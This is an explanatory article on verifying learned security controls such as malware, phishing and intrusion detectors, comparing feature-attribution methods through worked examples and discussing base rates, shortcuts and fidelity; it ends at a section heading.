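# Using explanations to verify AI-driven security controls, and what it costs in detection performance

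## What AI-driven security controls decide and why they must be verifiable

An AI-driven security control is a safeguard in which a learned model decides whether to allow, block, flag or respond to something. Older safeguards follow rules that a person wrote. For example, a firewall drops traffic to a listed port, and an antivirus program looks for a known sequence of bytes. To build a learned control, engineers usually give a training program many past examples labelled "malicious" or "harmless", for instance, and the program fits a model that reproduces the labels. No person writes the resulting rule, and larger models are too complex for anyone to read the rule from them afterwards. Verification means gathering evidence that the control does what it should, for the reasons it should. The people who need that evidence often didn't build the model. They may be a manager who has to approve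 it or an auditor who asks a year later why it locked someone's account.

### The decisions

A malware classifier inspects a file that an employee has just downloaded and either lets it open or quarantines it. A phishing classifier makes a similar choice about an email that links to a login page. Network intrusion detectors inspect traffic, and *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) lists source and destination addresses, protocol types, packet lengths and payload contents as typical inputs. From these, a detector might flag one machine as scanning another for open ports and cut the connection.

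Anomaly detectors need no description of the attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) defines anomaly detection as treating whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect, in contrast to signature detection, where someone decides in advance what bad behaviour looks like. If a payroll clerk's account copies ten thousand files at three in the morning, an anomaly detector can flag it even though no one has catalogued that attack. However, a patient intruder may train the detector to treat his activity as normal.

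Fraud and access scoring assigns a number to a payment or login attempt. If the number passes a limit, the bank or employer asks for a second proof of identity or locks the account. The newest controls use language models. In alert triage, the model reads an alert from another tool and the surrounding logs, then closes the alert or passes it to a human analyst. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) covers a related design in which the detector looks up reference material before it judges the traffic.

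Most of these models produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold that turns the score into a verdict. A wrong verdict can miss an attack, or it can cut off a server unnecessarily and stop a business for an afternoon. Researchers have worked on learned models for more than two decades, but network operators have been reluctant to deploy them. *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) attributes this mainly to the models' opacity, which forces operators to trust them blindly. The damage a mistake can do is a good reason not to trust them that way. Operators mostly do not trust these models in the paper's sense, which is being comfortable handing control over to them.

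### The reference monitor

Security engineers had a standard for verifying controls long before AI-driven controls. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, but worried that a legitimate user might write a program to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, file or device against a list of what that user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and a permission such as "read" or "write" in each cell.

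Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamperproof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Anderson argues that without the limit on size, nobody can know that the checks work correctly in all cases, so there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

Anderson's example of a system that failed was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check stopped whenever the supervisor program ran on the user's behalf, so it was not always invoked. The whole supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. Anderson also thought little of testing by attack, because hired teams do find flaws, but when they fail to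 break in, the system's security remains unknown.

Under this standard, a learned malware classifier must always be invoked, which is routine to arrange by having the operating system refuse to open a file until the classifier has returned a score. Making the classifier tamperproof is also mostly routine, although someone who can influence the training data can change the model without touching the file that holds it. The classifier fails outright on the requirement for complete analysis.

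Size is only part of the reason. Engineers have proved an operating-system kernel, seL4, correct, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) cites this as evidence that Anderson's standard can be met. But a proof needs a statement to prove, such as that no program reads a file without permission. Nobody can write an equivalent statement for "this file is malware", and if somebody could, there would be little need for a learned model. *Ring-0 by Default* applies Anderson's criteria to defences inside an AI agent (a language model that operates software tools) and concludes that they cannot be verified, because their effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can inspect. This is slightly too strong, since explanation methods permit some inspection, but they fall far short of assuring that the analysis is complete.

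Part of the old standard still applies if enforcement stays outside the model. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses a monitor that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy before the tool runs. The same separation works for a security control. A small conventional program can guarantee that every file passes through the classifier, that a score above 0.9 leads to quarantine, and that no score shuts down the payroll server, but not that a file scoring above 0.9 is malware.

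### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually offer test results instead of a proof. The three measures that matter are recall, the share of attacks that the control flags; the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags; and precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) emphasizes that recall and the false positive rate are meaningful only as a pair, measured on the same detector at the same threshold. Otherwise, a fall in false alarms could reflect either better detection or more missed attacks.

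Even an accurately reported pair of numbers can mislead, because the test data often share the flaws of the training data. Researchers normally collect one dataset, set aside a random part for testing and train on the rest. If all the attacks in the dataset came from one laboratory, a model that has learned to recognise the laboratory will pass the test. Willinger and colleagues call this a low bar. They add that the procedure can produce many models with equally high test scores that behave differently once deployed, and the scores are no help in choosing among them.

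The problem extends to papers at the four leading security conferences. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 of them for ten common methodological errors and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that would not be available in practice. The team also contacted the papers' authors, and all who replied agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the errors.

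A model trained on a benchmark can miss nearly every attack in other traffic. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) trained a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) on the public UNSW-NB15 dataset, then tested it on separate laboratory traffic containing 105 attacks. The model detected one attack and raised no false positives, so it would have looked perfect judged by its false positive rate alone. Suricata, a conventional rule-based detector, found 61 of the same attacks but raised 97 false positives. The trial covered only 538 events, too few to show much about long-run performance, but a recall of about 1% is hard to attribute to chance.

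Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning detectors should be expected to do worse on live traffic than on benchmarks. Machine learning is good at recognising activity similar to its training data, and in a benchmark everything belongs to a category that the training data contain. Live network traffic is far more varied, and the attack that matters most may be one that nobody has recorded. They also pointed to the gap between classifying a record and giving an operator a finding to act on, which is the starting point for much of the case for explaining verdicts. An alert that traffic is unusual may be correct and still not tell the operator whether to shut the system down.

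A test set records what attackers did before they encountered the control, but once it is in place, they also have a reason to change whatever gives them away. Arp and colleagues found unsuitable assumptions about the attacker in more than half of the papers they reviewed. They note that a model that depends on only a few features may be easier to evade than one built with attack in mind. An explanation is easier to read when it lists only a few decisive features, so making a model easy to explain may sometimes conflict with making it hard to evade.

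Then there is the rarity of attacks, which can spoil a control even if the test data are perfect and the attackers stand still. Let π be the base rate (the share of all inspected items that are really malicious), R the recall and F the false positive rate. As a fraction of everything inspected, πR is correctly flagged attacks and (1−π)F is harmless material flagged by mistake, which gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1−π)F)

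Suppose a mail filter inspects one million messages a day, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its recall is 99% and its false positive rate is 1%, which would look excellent in most publications. It flags 990 of the 1,000 malicious messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 990 out of 10,980, or 9%. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to about 50%. Accuracy hides the low precision, because the filter classifies 99.0% of messages correctly. A filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

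Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection with a harsher example. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Anyone can put their own site's numbers into the formula. How people respond to so many false alarms is less certain. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

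Better models reduce false alerts, but many remain. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a drop in the false positive rate from about 5.5% to 2.0% on a public dataset, with recall near 98.8%. At 50,000 flows an hour, the paper's illustrative traffic volume, that drop would cut false alerts from roughly 2,750 to 1,000 an hour, which is still one every few seconds.

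### Explanations and their fidelity

If test scores are not enough to verify a control, the verifier needs to see the reasons for its verdicts. One option is an interpretable model, whose computation a person can read directly. The usual example is a small decision tree, which checks a few features of a network flow in a fixed order, so the path through the checks is the reason for the verdict. The other option is to keep an opaque model and use a separate procedure to compute a post hoc explanation after the verdict, such as a list of the features that contributed most to a "malicious" label. Bhusal and colleagues observe that complex models often outperform simple ones on raw data such as system logs, and that this has led security tools towards opaque models and therefore post hoc methods.

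What a verifier can try depends on access. With white-box access one can read the model's parameters and follow the computation inside. With black-box access one can only submit inputs and look at the answers, which is the usual position of a customer who has bought a product. (The vocabulary is untidy. Many authors, Willinger and colleagues among them, call a model a "black box" when nobody can understand it, even its builders, who have all the access there is.)

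A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model because it comes from a separate procedure. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Willinger and colleagues, who extract decision trees from opaque models, measure it as the tree's accuracy in reproducing the model's verdicts. A tree that gives the same verdict as the model on 970 flows out of 1,000 has 97% fidelity, even if the model is wrong about half of them. Fidelity can therefore be high when detection performance, which measures how often the model's verdicts are correct, is low, or the reverse.

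Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on harmless Android apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores. A linear classifier adds up one weight per feature, so its weights explain exactly how it works. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards "harmless". The explanation was accurate and exposed a flaw in the model, which had partly learned to tell app stores apart. When the harmless apps and malware both came from Google Play, recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846.

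Conversely, suppose a port-scan detector works well, even on unfamiliar networks, because it picks up the order in which a machine tries ports. A post hoc method attributes its verdicts to many brief connections and failed logins. An analyst would find this explanation convincing because port scans do look like that, but it doesn't describe what this model computes. The mismatch does no harm until an attacker shuffles the port order. Recall then collapses, and an auditor who approved a hundred such explanations has had no warning.

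### Five claims to verify

Someone who must approve or audit a control will usually want to support one or more of these claims:

1. The control uses evidence that is relevant to security.
2. It does not rest on shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the dataset but have nothing to do with the attack.
3. Its explanations are true of the model.
4. The explanations stay true when an attacker chooses the input.
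5. A person can check a decision in the time available.

Explanations are most directly useful for checking relevance. The verifier collects them for many verdicts and asks an expert whether the features they identify fit the attack. For example, brief connections and a low rate of successful logins fit a port scan. Without any explanation method, the verifier can also replay the same attack from another address at another hour and check whether the verdict stays the same.

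An explanation can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, as it did with the Google Play address, but even many explanations that reveal no shortcut cannot prove that none exists, just as a failed break-in did not prove a system secure for Anderson. Testing the model on data from a different network or a later month is a better check, as is retraining it without the suspect feature. Arp and colleagues advise stating the control's purpose beforehand, because a correlation that is spurious for one purpose may be a valid signal for another. For example, a block of internet addresses is a valid signal for a filter meant to stop this week's campaign, but useless for a detector meant to catch new attackers.

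A security expert cannot tell whether an explanation is true of the model just by reading it. The expert has to test it against the model, for instance by changing the features that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the verdict changes. Explanations can support the claims about relevance and shortcuts only if they are true of the model. Bhusal and colleagues found that explanation methods differ widely in the features they mark as relevant to a verdict, so one cannot assume that an explanation is faithful to the model.

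Controls that receive hostile input need to be tested with attacks on both the control and its explanations, which Bhusal and colleagues report can also be manipulated. Arp and colleagues recommend white-box attacks on the model where possible, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, concedes that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, cannot remove every risk, but argues for using it wherever people can define the property formally. In a learned control, formal verification applies to the conventional program around the model, and perhaps to a narrow property of the model itself, such as that changing a file's timestamp never changes the verdict.

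Testing the claim that explanations save time requires timing analysts as they check the control's decisions. In the mail-filter example, the control flags 10,980 messages a day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 915 hours, a full day's work for more than a hundred people. If a good explanation cut each check to thirty seconds, eleven or twelve people could do it, but only a trial with real analysts would show how many of those quick checks were correct.

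## Explaining a single verdict with feature scores

An explanation that an analyst can check in thirty seconds is usually a short list of features with their scores. For a single verdict on an input with features x₁ to xₙ, a feature attribution method gives each feature a score, which is positive if the feature pushed the model towards the verdict and negative if it pushed the model away. Methods define "pushed" differently, so their scores for the same verdict can differ even when each is calculated correctly.

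### Drebin and the linear case

Some models contain the list already. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, in *Drebin* (2014), presented an early explainable malware detector for Android phones. Drebin reads an app's code and its manifest (the file in which the app declares the permissions it wants) without running the app. It notes which of about 545,000 strings occur there, such as a permission, a call to a system function or a web address. Each string is a feature whose value is 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Training gives every feature s a weight wₛ, and the app's score is the sum

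f(x) = Σ wₛ, over every feature s that the app contains

Drebin counts an app as malware if its score exceeds a threshold. While adding up the weights, it keeps the k largest and puts the corresponding features into sentence templates, so the user reads "App uses hardware feature camera" instead of a technical string. This takes almost no extra computation. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) points out that the relevance values are the model's own weights, so the list also has perfect fidelity. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) gives the general form for a linear model as weight times feature value.

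On a random split of its data, Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. But its score is a sum of feature weights, so it cannot account for evidence that matters only in combination. For example, permission to send text messages adds the same amount to the score of a messaging app as to that of a torch app. Models that can account for such combinations do not have one fixed weight per feature, so the attribution method has to divide the combined effect among the features.

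### A phishing score with an interaction

Suppose a phishing filter looks at two features of an email. A is 1 if the email links to a newly registered domain, and B is 1 if the linked page contains a login form. The score is

f = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.5AB

An email with neither feature scores 0.1, one with only the new domain scores 0.3, and one with only the login form scores 0.2. The email in question has both and scores 0.9. Of that, 0.5 comes from the combination, because many harmless sites are new and many harmless pages have login forms, but a login form on a week-old domain is suspicious. The methods below differ mainly in how they assign this 0.5 to the two features.

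### Methods that use the model's parameters

The simplest white-box method takes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest stay where they are. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, give the formula as rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, where rᵢ is the relevance of feature i. Software computes it by working backwards through the network. For the phishing email,

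∂f/∂A = 0.2 + 0.5B = 0.7

∂f/∂B = 0.1 + 0.5A = 0.6

These values are sensitivities. Each includes the full 0.5 from the combination, because removing either feature removes the combination. They add up to 1.3, which is more than the score, so they can't be read as shares of it.

Gradients can also miss a feature completely. For example, a login detector's score might rise by 0.1 with each failed attempt up to ten and then stay at 1. For an account with fifty failures, one more or one fewer doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though the failures are the only reason for the alert. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard this as a fundamental weakness. They require a feature to receive a non-zero attribution if an input and a baseline input differ only in that feature and get different scores.

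Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts at a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, collecting gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value. In the login detector, the line from zero to fifty failures includes the first ten, where the gradient is 0.1. The average gradient over the whole line is 0.02, so the failures get credit for 50 × 0.02 = 1, which is the full rise in the detector's output.

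For the phishing email, take the baseline A = 0, B = 0. At a point α along the line, both features equal α, so

new domain: ∫₀¹ (0.2 + 0.5α) dα = 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45

login form: ∫₀¹ (0.1 + 0.5α) dα = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35

The two add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and the baseline's 0.1. This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it on practically any neural network. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. They recommend comparing the total with the difference in scores each time and adding points if the two differ. An auditor can ask for this comparison, but it only shows that the software calculated the sum properly.

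Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and hands it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. The total has to stay the same in all L layers:

Σ rᵢ¹ = Σ rᵢ² = … = Σ rᵢᴸ

DeepLIFT works backwards in much the same way, but it divides the difference between the input's score and a baseline's score, so that Σ rᵢ = f(x) − f(x′). Suppose a small network computes the combination in the phishing score with a hidden unit h = max(0, A + B − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, and then outputs 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.5h. When both features are present, A + B − 1 rises from −1 at the all-zero baseline to 1, and A and B each contribute half of that rise. DeepLIFT's basic rule therefore gives each feature half of the unit's 0.5, so the scores are again 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B. LRP divides the full 0.9,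 so its rules must also determine how to treat the constant 0.1, which comes from neither feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT attributions depend on the network's implementation. They built two networks that return the same output for every input, yet each method gave different attributions for the same input in the two networks. The explanations might therefore change when a vendor rebuilds a detector, even if every verdict stays the same. This is a defect if the auditor only cares about the detector's behaviour, but less clearly so if the auditor wants to know how this particular network arrives at its answer.

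The case for Integrated Gradients over its relatives is weaker than it first looked. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only method of its kind that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that a curved path from baseline to input can also satisfy completeness and the other main axioms, except possibly symmetry. The straight line is a sensible convention, but the axioms don't determine where it should start.

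### The choice of baseline

Start the same calculation from the baseline A = 1, B = 0, an email that links to a new domain but has no login form. A stays at 1 the whole way and only B moves, so

new domain: (1 − 1) × 0.7 = 0, since the average gradient along this line is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 and any gradient times zero is zero

login form: (1 − 0) × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.6

The 0.7 is the gradient at the email. The formula strictly uses the average gradient, 0.45, but the domain feature has the same value in the email and the baseline, so the product is zero either way. The total of 0.6 is 0.9 minus this baseline's 0.3.

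With the all-zero baseline, the scores explain why this email gets 0.9 when an email with neither feature gets 0.1. With the other baseline, they explain why it gets 0.9 when an ordinary email from a new domain gets 0.3. The second comparison may be more useful to an analyst whose queue contains only emails from new domains. But someone who sees "new domain: 0" without the baseline could wrongly conclude that the filter ignores the age of the domain. The same email from an old domain would get 0.2.

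Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They use a black image for pictures and an all-zero embedding (the list of numbers by which a network represents a word) for text. Security data rarely have an equivalent. In Drebin, all zeros means an app with none of the listed strings, which is odd but easy to interpret as "no evidence". But no real network flow has zero packets, zero bytes and port 0, so a typical harmless flow from the same network is easier to reason about as a baseline, even if its score is a little above zero.

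A zero baseline also gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ vanishes, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out. Suppose a flow is suspicious because the server sent nothing back. "Bytes returned" is then 0 in both the flow and the baseline, so the decisive feature scores zero. The paper suggests there may be no baseline that works for every input and stays close to real data. An auditor should at least ask for the baseline along with the scores, and should prefer one that the developer fixed beforehand, since a developer who chooses it later can pick one that hides an embarrassing feature.

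### Methods that only query the model

Occlusion, the simplest black-box method, replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and records how far the score falls. Without the new domain, the phishing email's score drops from 0.9 to 0.2, so the domain gets 0.7. Without the login form, it drops to 0.3, so the form gets 0.6. These values match the gradients only because the score is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. In the login detector, occlusion would remove all fifty failures at once and measure the full drop that the gradient did not show.

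Occlusion can miss redundant evidence. If a malware detector raises the alarm for either of two suspicious function calls and the file contains both, removing one doesn't change the detector's output. Both calls therefore score zero, and the analyst sees an alert with no apparent reason.

LIME removes features in random combinations. It creates a series of altered copies x̃₁ to x̃ₗ of the input by setting random entries to 0, asks the model about each copy, and fits a linear model g to the answers by minimising

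Σ πₓ(x̃ᵢ) × (f(x̃ᵢ) − g(x̃ᵢ))²

The weight πₓ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation, so LIME explains the model through a local surrogate, a simple model that only has to match the full model near one input.

The phishing filter allows only four different emails, so one can do the fit by hand. If all four count equally, the best fit is g = −0.025 + 0.45A + 0.35B. It gives the flagged email 0.775 instead of 0.9 and is also off by 0.125 on each of the other three, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the extra effect of the two features together. If the weighting ignores the email with both features removed, the fit matches the remaining three exactly and the coefficients become 0.7 and 0.6. A weighting that favours close copies without ignoring that email gives coefficients in between. LIME's scores therefore depend on the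 weighting, which the finished list does not show.

SHAP fixes the weighting by an argument from game theory. It treats the features as players who produce the score together and looks for a fair division, the Shapley value. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. For the phishing email there are two possible orders:

- domain first: the domain adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, then the form adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6
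- form first: the form adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, then the domain adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

The averages are (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 for the domain and (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 for the form. In general, with N the set of all n features and f(S) the score when only the features in S are present,

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], over every S ⊆ N that does not contain i

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before feature i.

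Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree here because the phishing score is a sum of products of features that are either 0 or 1. They can differ for other kinds of score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because the score stays at zero until both features have changed from zero to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle the choice.

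Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because n features have n! orders. SHAP therefore samples altered copies of the input and fits a linear model, as LIME does. According to Bhusal and colleagues, SHAP weights each copy by how much its combination of features counts in the Shapley calculation, while LIME weights it by closeness to the original. SHAP is also slower than LIME.

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values efficiently for tree ensembles, such as random forests, by using the structure of the trees. It needs access to the trees, so it is not a black-box method, although SHAP in general is. Its running time still varies widely between models. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, timed it on detectors for attacks on internet-connected devices. Explaining 5,000 records took 700.759 seconds for a random forest but 1.471 seconds for XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another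 so that each corrects the errors of those before it. This works out to about 140 milliseconds per verdict for the random forest and 0.3 for XGBoost. At 50,000 flows an hour, explaining every verdict from this random forest would take nearly two hours of computing for each hour of traffic.

### LEMNA and dependent features

LIME's linear surrogate treats features as independent. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued in *LEMNA* that security data often violate this assumption. One of their detectors reads a compiled program as a sequence of bytes and marks where each function begins, a first step in reverse-engineering malware. A byte means little without its neighbours. They also argued that the boundary between a network's verdicts can curve sharply close to the input, so that LIME's altered copies of the input fall outside the region where a linear model fits. Explanations of bytes need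 to be more precise than explanations of photographs, because highlighting the wrong byte can badly mislead an analyst.

LEMNA is a black-box method that replaces LIME's single linear model with a mixture of K of them:

y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖx + εₖ)

Here πₖ is the weight of the k-th linear model, βₖ is its list of coefficients and εₖ is its random error. Two linear models can fit the phishing filter exactly. One, with coefficients 0.7 and 0.6, fits the flagged email and the two emails that each lack one feature. The other fits the email that lacks both.

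To handle neighbours, LEMNA adds a constraint called the fused lasso to each linear model, where M is the number of features:

Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ S, for j from 2 to M

The left side adds up the differences between the coefficients of adjacent features. If S is small, neighbours must have nearly equal coefficients, so they tend to enter the explanation as a group. In a product review, the explanation can then be the phrase "not worth the price", whereas a method that treats each word separately might pick out only "not".

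LEMNA generates copies of the input by blanking out random features, as LIME does, and scores them with the detector. It starts with a guess at the K models, then alternates between assigning copies to models and refitting each model to its copies until the result settles. Finally, it picks the linear model that fits best around the input and reports the features with the largest coefficients. Guo and colleagues used 500 copies and K = 6, and one explanation took about 10 seconds. In one example, the detector correctly marks the byte 83 as the start of a function, and LEMNA attributes this mainly to the bytes with value 90 just before it. The explanation is plausible because 90 is an instruction that does nothing on this type of processor, and compilers often use it to fill the gap between functions.

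They set S to 0.0001 for the bytes and to 10,000 for a detector of malicious PDF files, a value so large that the constraint has almost no effect. The fused lasso only makes sense if the order of the features is meaningful. The PDF detector uses 135 features, such as the number of JavaScript markers, and there is no reason to expect neighboring ones to be similar.

Part of the original case for LEMNA has not held up. Guo and colleagues wrote that no existing explanation method worked well on recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step and are common in security. But Warnecke and colleagues list gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP as methods that support recurrent networks. They applied most of these methods to a recurrent network for finding vulnerabilities in source code, and to detectors for malicious PDFs and Android apps. Bhusal and colleagues add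 that LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP on security tasks.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input differs from the most similar input that would have received the opposite verdict, without giving feature scores. Bhusal and colleagues name DeepAID as a counterfactual method for security. If the phishing filter blocks every email scoring above 0.5, either change alone would have let the same email through: linking to an old domain or removing the login form. Such an explanation is easy to use for an employee whose legitimate email was blocked and, unfortunately, for an attacker trying to get past the filter.

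The table gives the results for the phishing email, with the question that each of them answers.

| Method | Needs | New domain | Login form | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | parameters | 0.7 | 0.6 | How sensitive is the score to a small change in this feature? |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | parameters | 0.45 | 0.35 | How does the rise from an email with neither feature divide up? |
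| Integrated Gradients, baseline A = 1, B = 0 | parameters | 0 | 0.6 | What sets this email apart from others that link to new domains? |
| Occlusion | scores | 0.7 | 0.6 | How far would the score fall without this one feature? |
| Shapley values, all-zero baseline | scores | 0.45 | 0.35 | What does this feature add on average over all orders of arrival? |
| LIME, equal weights | scores | 0.45 | 0.35 | Which linear formula best imitates the filter around this email? |

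### Reading an Android malware verdict

For FakeInstaller, the most widespread malware family in its data, the Drebin paper averaged each feature's contribution over all samples. The top five features were a suspicious call to sendSMS (1.12), the permission SEND_SMS (0.84), telephony hardware (0.57), a restricted call to sendTextMessage (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). The malware hides in copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages to numbers that its makers own. An analyst who knows this can see that the detector has used relevant evidence.

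The analyst should not count the five features as independent clues, because four of them describe one ability, sending text messages, and an app that requests permission to use text messages automatically acquires the telephony feature. The detector divides the weight it gives to text messaging among several related features. Different training data might have led to a different division, which would change the ranking even if the verdicts stayed the same.

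Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, extended Drebin's lists to nonlinear models. They multiplied each gradient by the feature's value, because plain gradients tend to highlight many features that the app doesn't contain. They then scaled the results so that the absolute values added up to 100%, with positive numbers pointing towards malware. A random forest has no usable gradient because its output changes in jumps, so they trained a smooth model to imitate the forest and explained that model instead. The smooth model reached over 99% agreement with the forest, but the scores still describe the smooth model rather than the forest itself.

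One example is a harmless app that the linear detector flagged by mistake. The permission SEND_SMS has the largest score, 26.9%. It occurs in 54% of the malware in the dataset and 3% of the harmless apps, so it makes sense that the detector relies on it. LAUNCHER, which marks an app that the user can start from the home screen, has the second largest score in size, −15.4%. About 96% of harmless apps have it, but so does 94% of malware. An analyst can conclude that the detector flagged the app largely for its text messaging, check whether the app has a good reason to send texts, and release it if it does.

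Negative scores need more careful interpretation. In this case READ_CONTACTS, the permission to read the address book, gets −4.6%, which counts towards the app being harmless, even though the permission is over three times as common in malware as in harmless apps in the dataset. The likely reason is that training fits all the weights together, and this permission often accompanies others that already count heavily towards malware, so its own weight corrects for the excess. The score describes the model accurately, but it would be wrong to conclude that apps with this permission are less likely to be malware. Tolay makes the general point that attributions describe associations inside a trained model and do not establish that a feature is causally relevant.

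A top-ten list can also leave out most of the reasons. For the misclassified app, the ten features account for 88% of the total. For a sample of the Plankton malware family, the largest single score is 3% and the top ten make up only 21%. Both lists would look the same length to an analyst, so the display ought to include the share of the total that the list covers.

A method that gives absent features a score of zero also cannot show how the lack of those features affected the verdict. The Drebin paper reports that many of its false alarms were apps that used text messages, accessed sensitive data and showed very little harmless behaviour. These apps were flagged partly because nothing in them lowered the score.

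An attribution also doesn't reveal intent. "Sends text messages" can top the list for both a messaging app and a piece of malware, and the user has to judge whether that fits the app's purpose. Conversely, Drebin could not reliably detect one family, Gappusin, even though the analysts could often find features that matched its description, including the address of its server. Gappusin mainly downloads other malicious apps, and there were too few of these features to push the score over the threshold.

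The scores for one verdict don't always apply to the next. They do in Drebin, because SEND_SMS has the same weight in every app. In the phishing filter, the new domain scored 0.45 for one email, but new domains add only 0.2 to emails without a login form. Averaging many explanations gives some idea of how a model generally behaves, and Melis and colleagues do this for each malware family, but they warn that an average can hide a feature that matters greatly in a few samples.

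### Choosing a method

The choice of method usually depends first on access. A customer who can submit inputs and see scores can use occlusion, LIME, SHAP or LEMNA. Occlusion takes one query per feature plus one for the original, while LIME and LEMNA took 500 per verdict in experiments by Guo and colleagues, so a query limit may determine which method is practical. If the product returns only "block" or "allow", the explanations become coarser. In the phishing example, a threshold of 0.5 blocks only the email with both features, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5 instead of the 0.45 and 0.35 obtained from scores. An organisation that expects to audit a product should therefore ask for scores in the contract, and preferably for the parameters too.

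With full access to the model, the choice of method depends mostly on the model's type. For a linear model, multiplying each feature's weight by its value gives exact scores, so nothing more elaborate is necessary. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP avoids the need for a smooth imitation of the model, but someone should time it on the actual model before promising an explanation with every alert. For neural networks, Integrated Gradients is a reasonable default because it needs no changes to the network and the total of its scores is easy to check. Warnecke and colleagues rate it and LRP as the best general choices among the six methods they tested.

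The type of data determines what counts as a feature. In a table of flow statistics, each column can be a feature, but if the software has split "protocol" into separate columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP, the analyst will want a single score for the protocol. If the method satisfies completeness, the sum of the three scores is meaningful. In an email or a byte sequence, each word or byte enters the network as an embedding, so Integrated Gradients runs on the embeddings and the software adds up the scores within each one to get a single score per word or byte. LEMNA's grouping is worth trying where neighbours belong together, as in machine code. Some well-known methods can't be used on these types of data. Bhusal and colleagues note that Grad-CAM, for example, works only on convolutional networks for images.

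## Turning a detector's behaviour into trees and response rules

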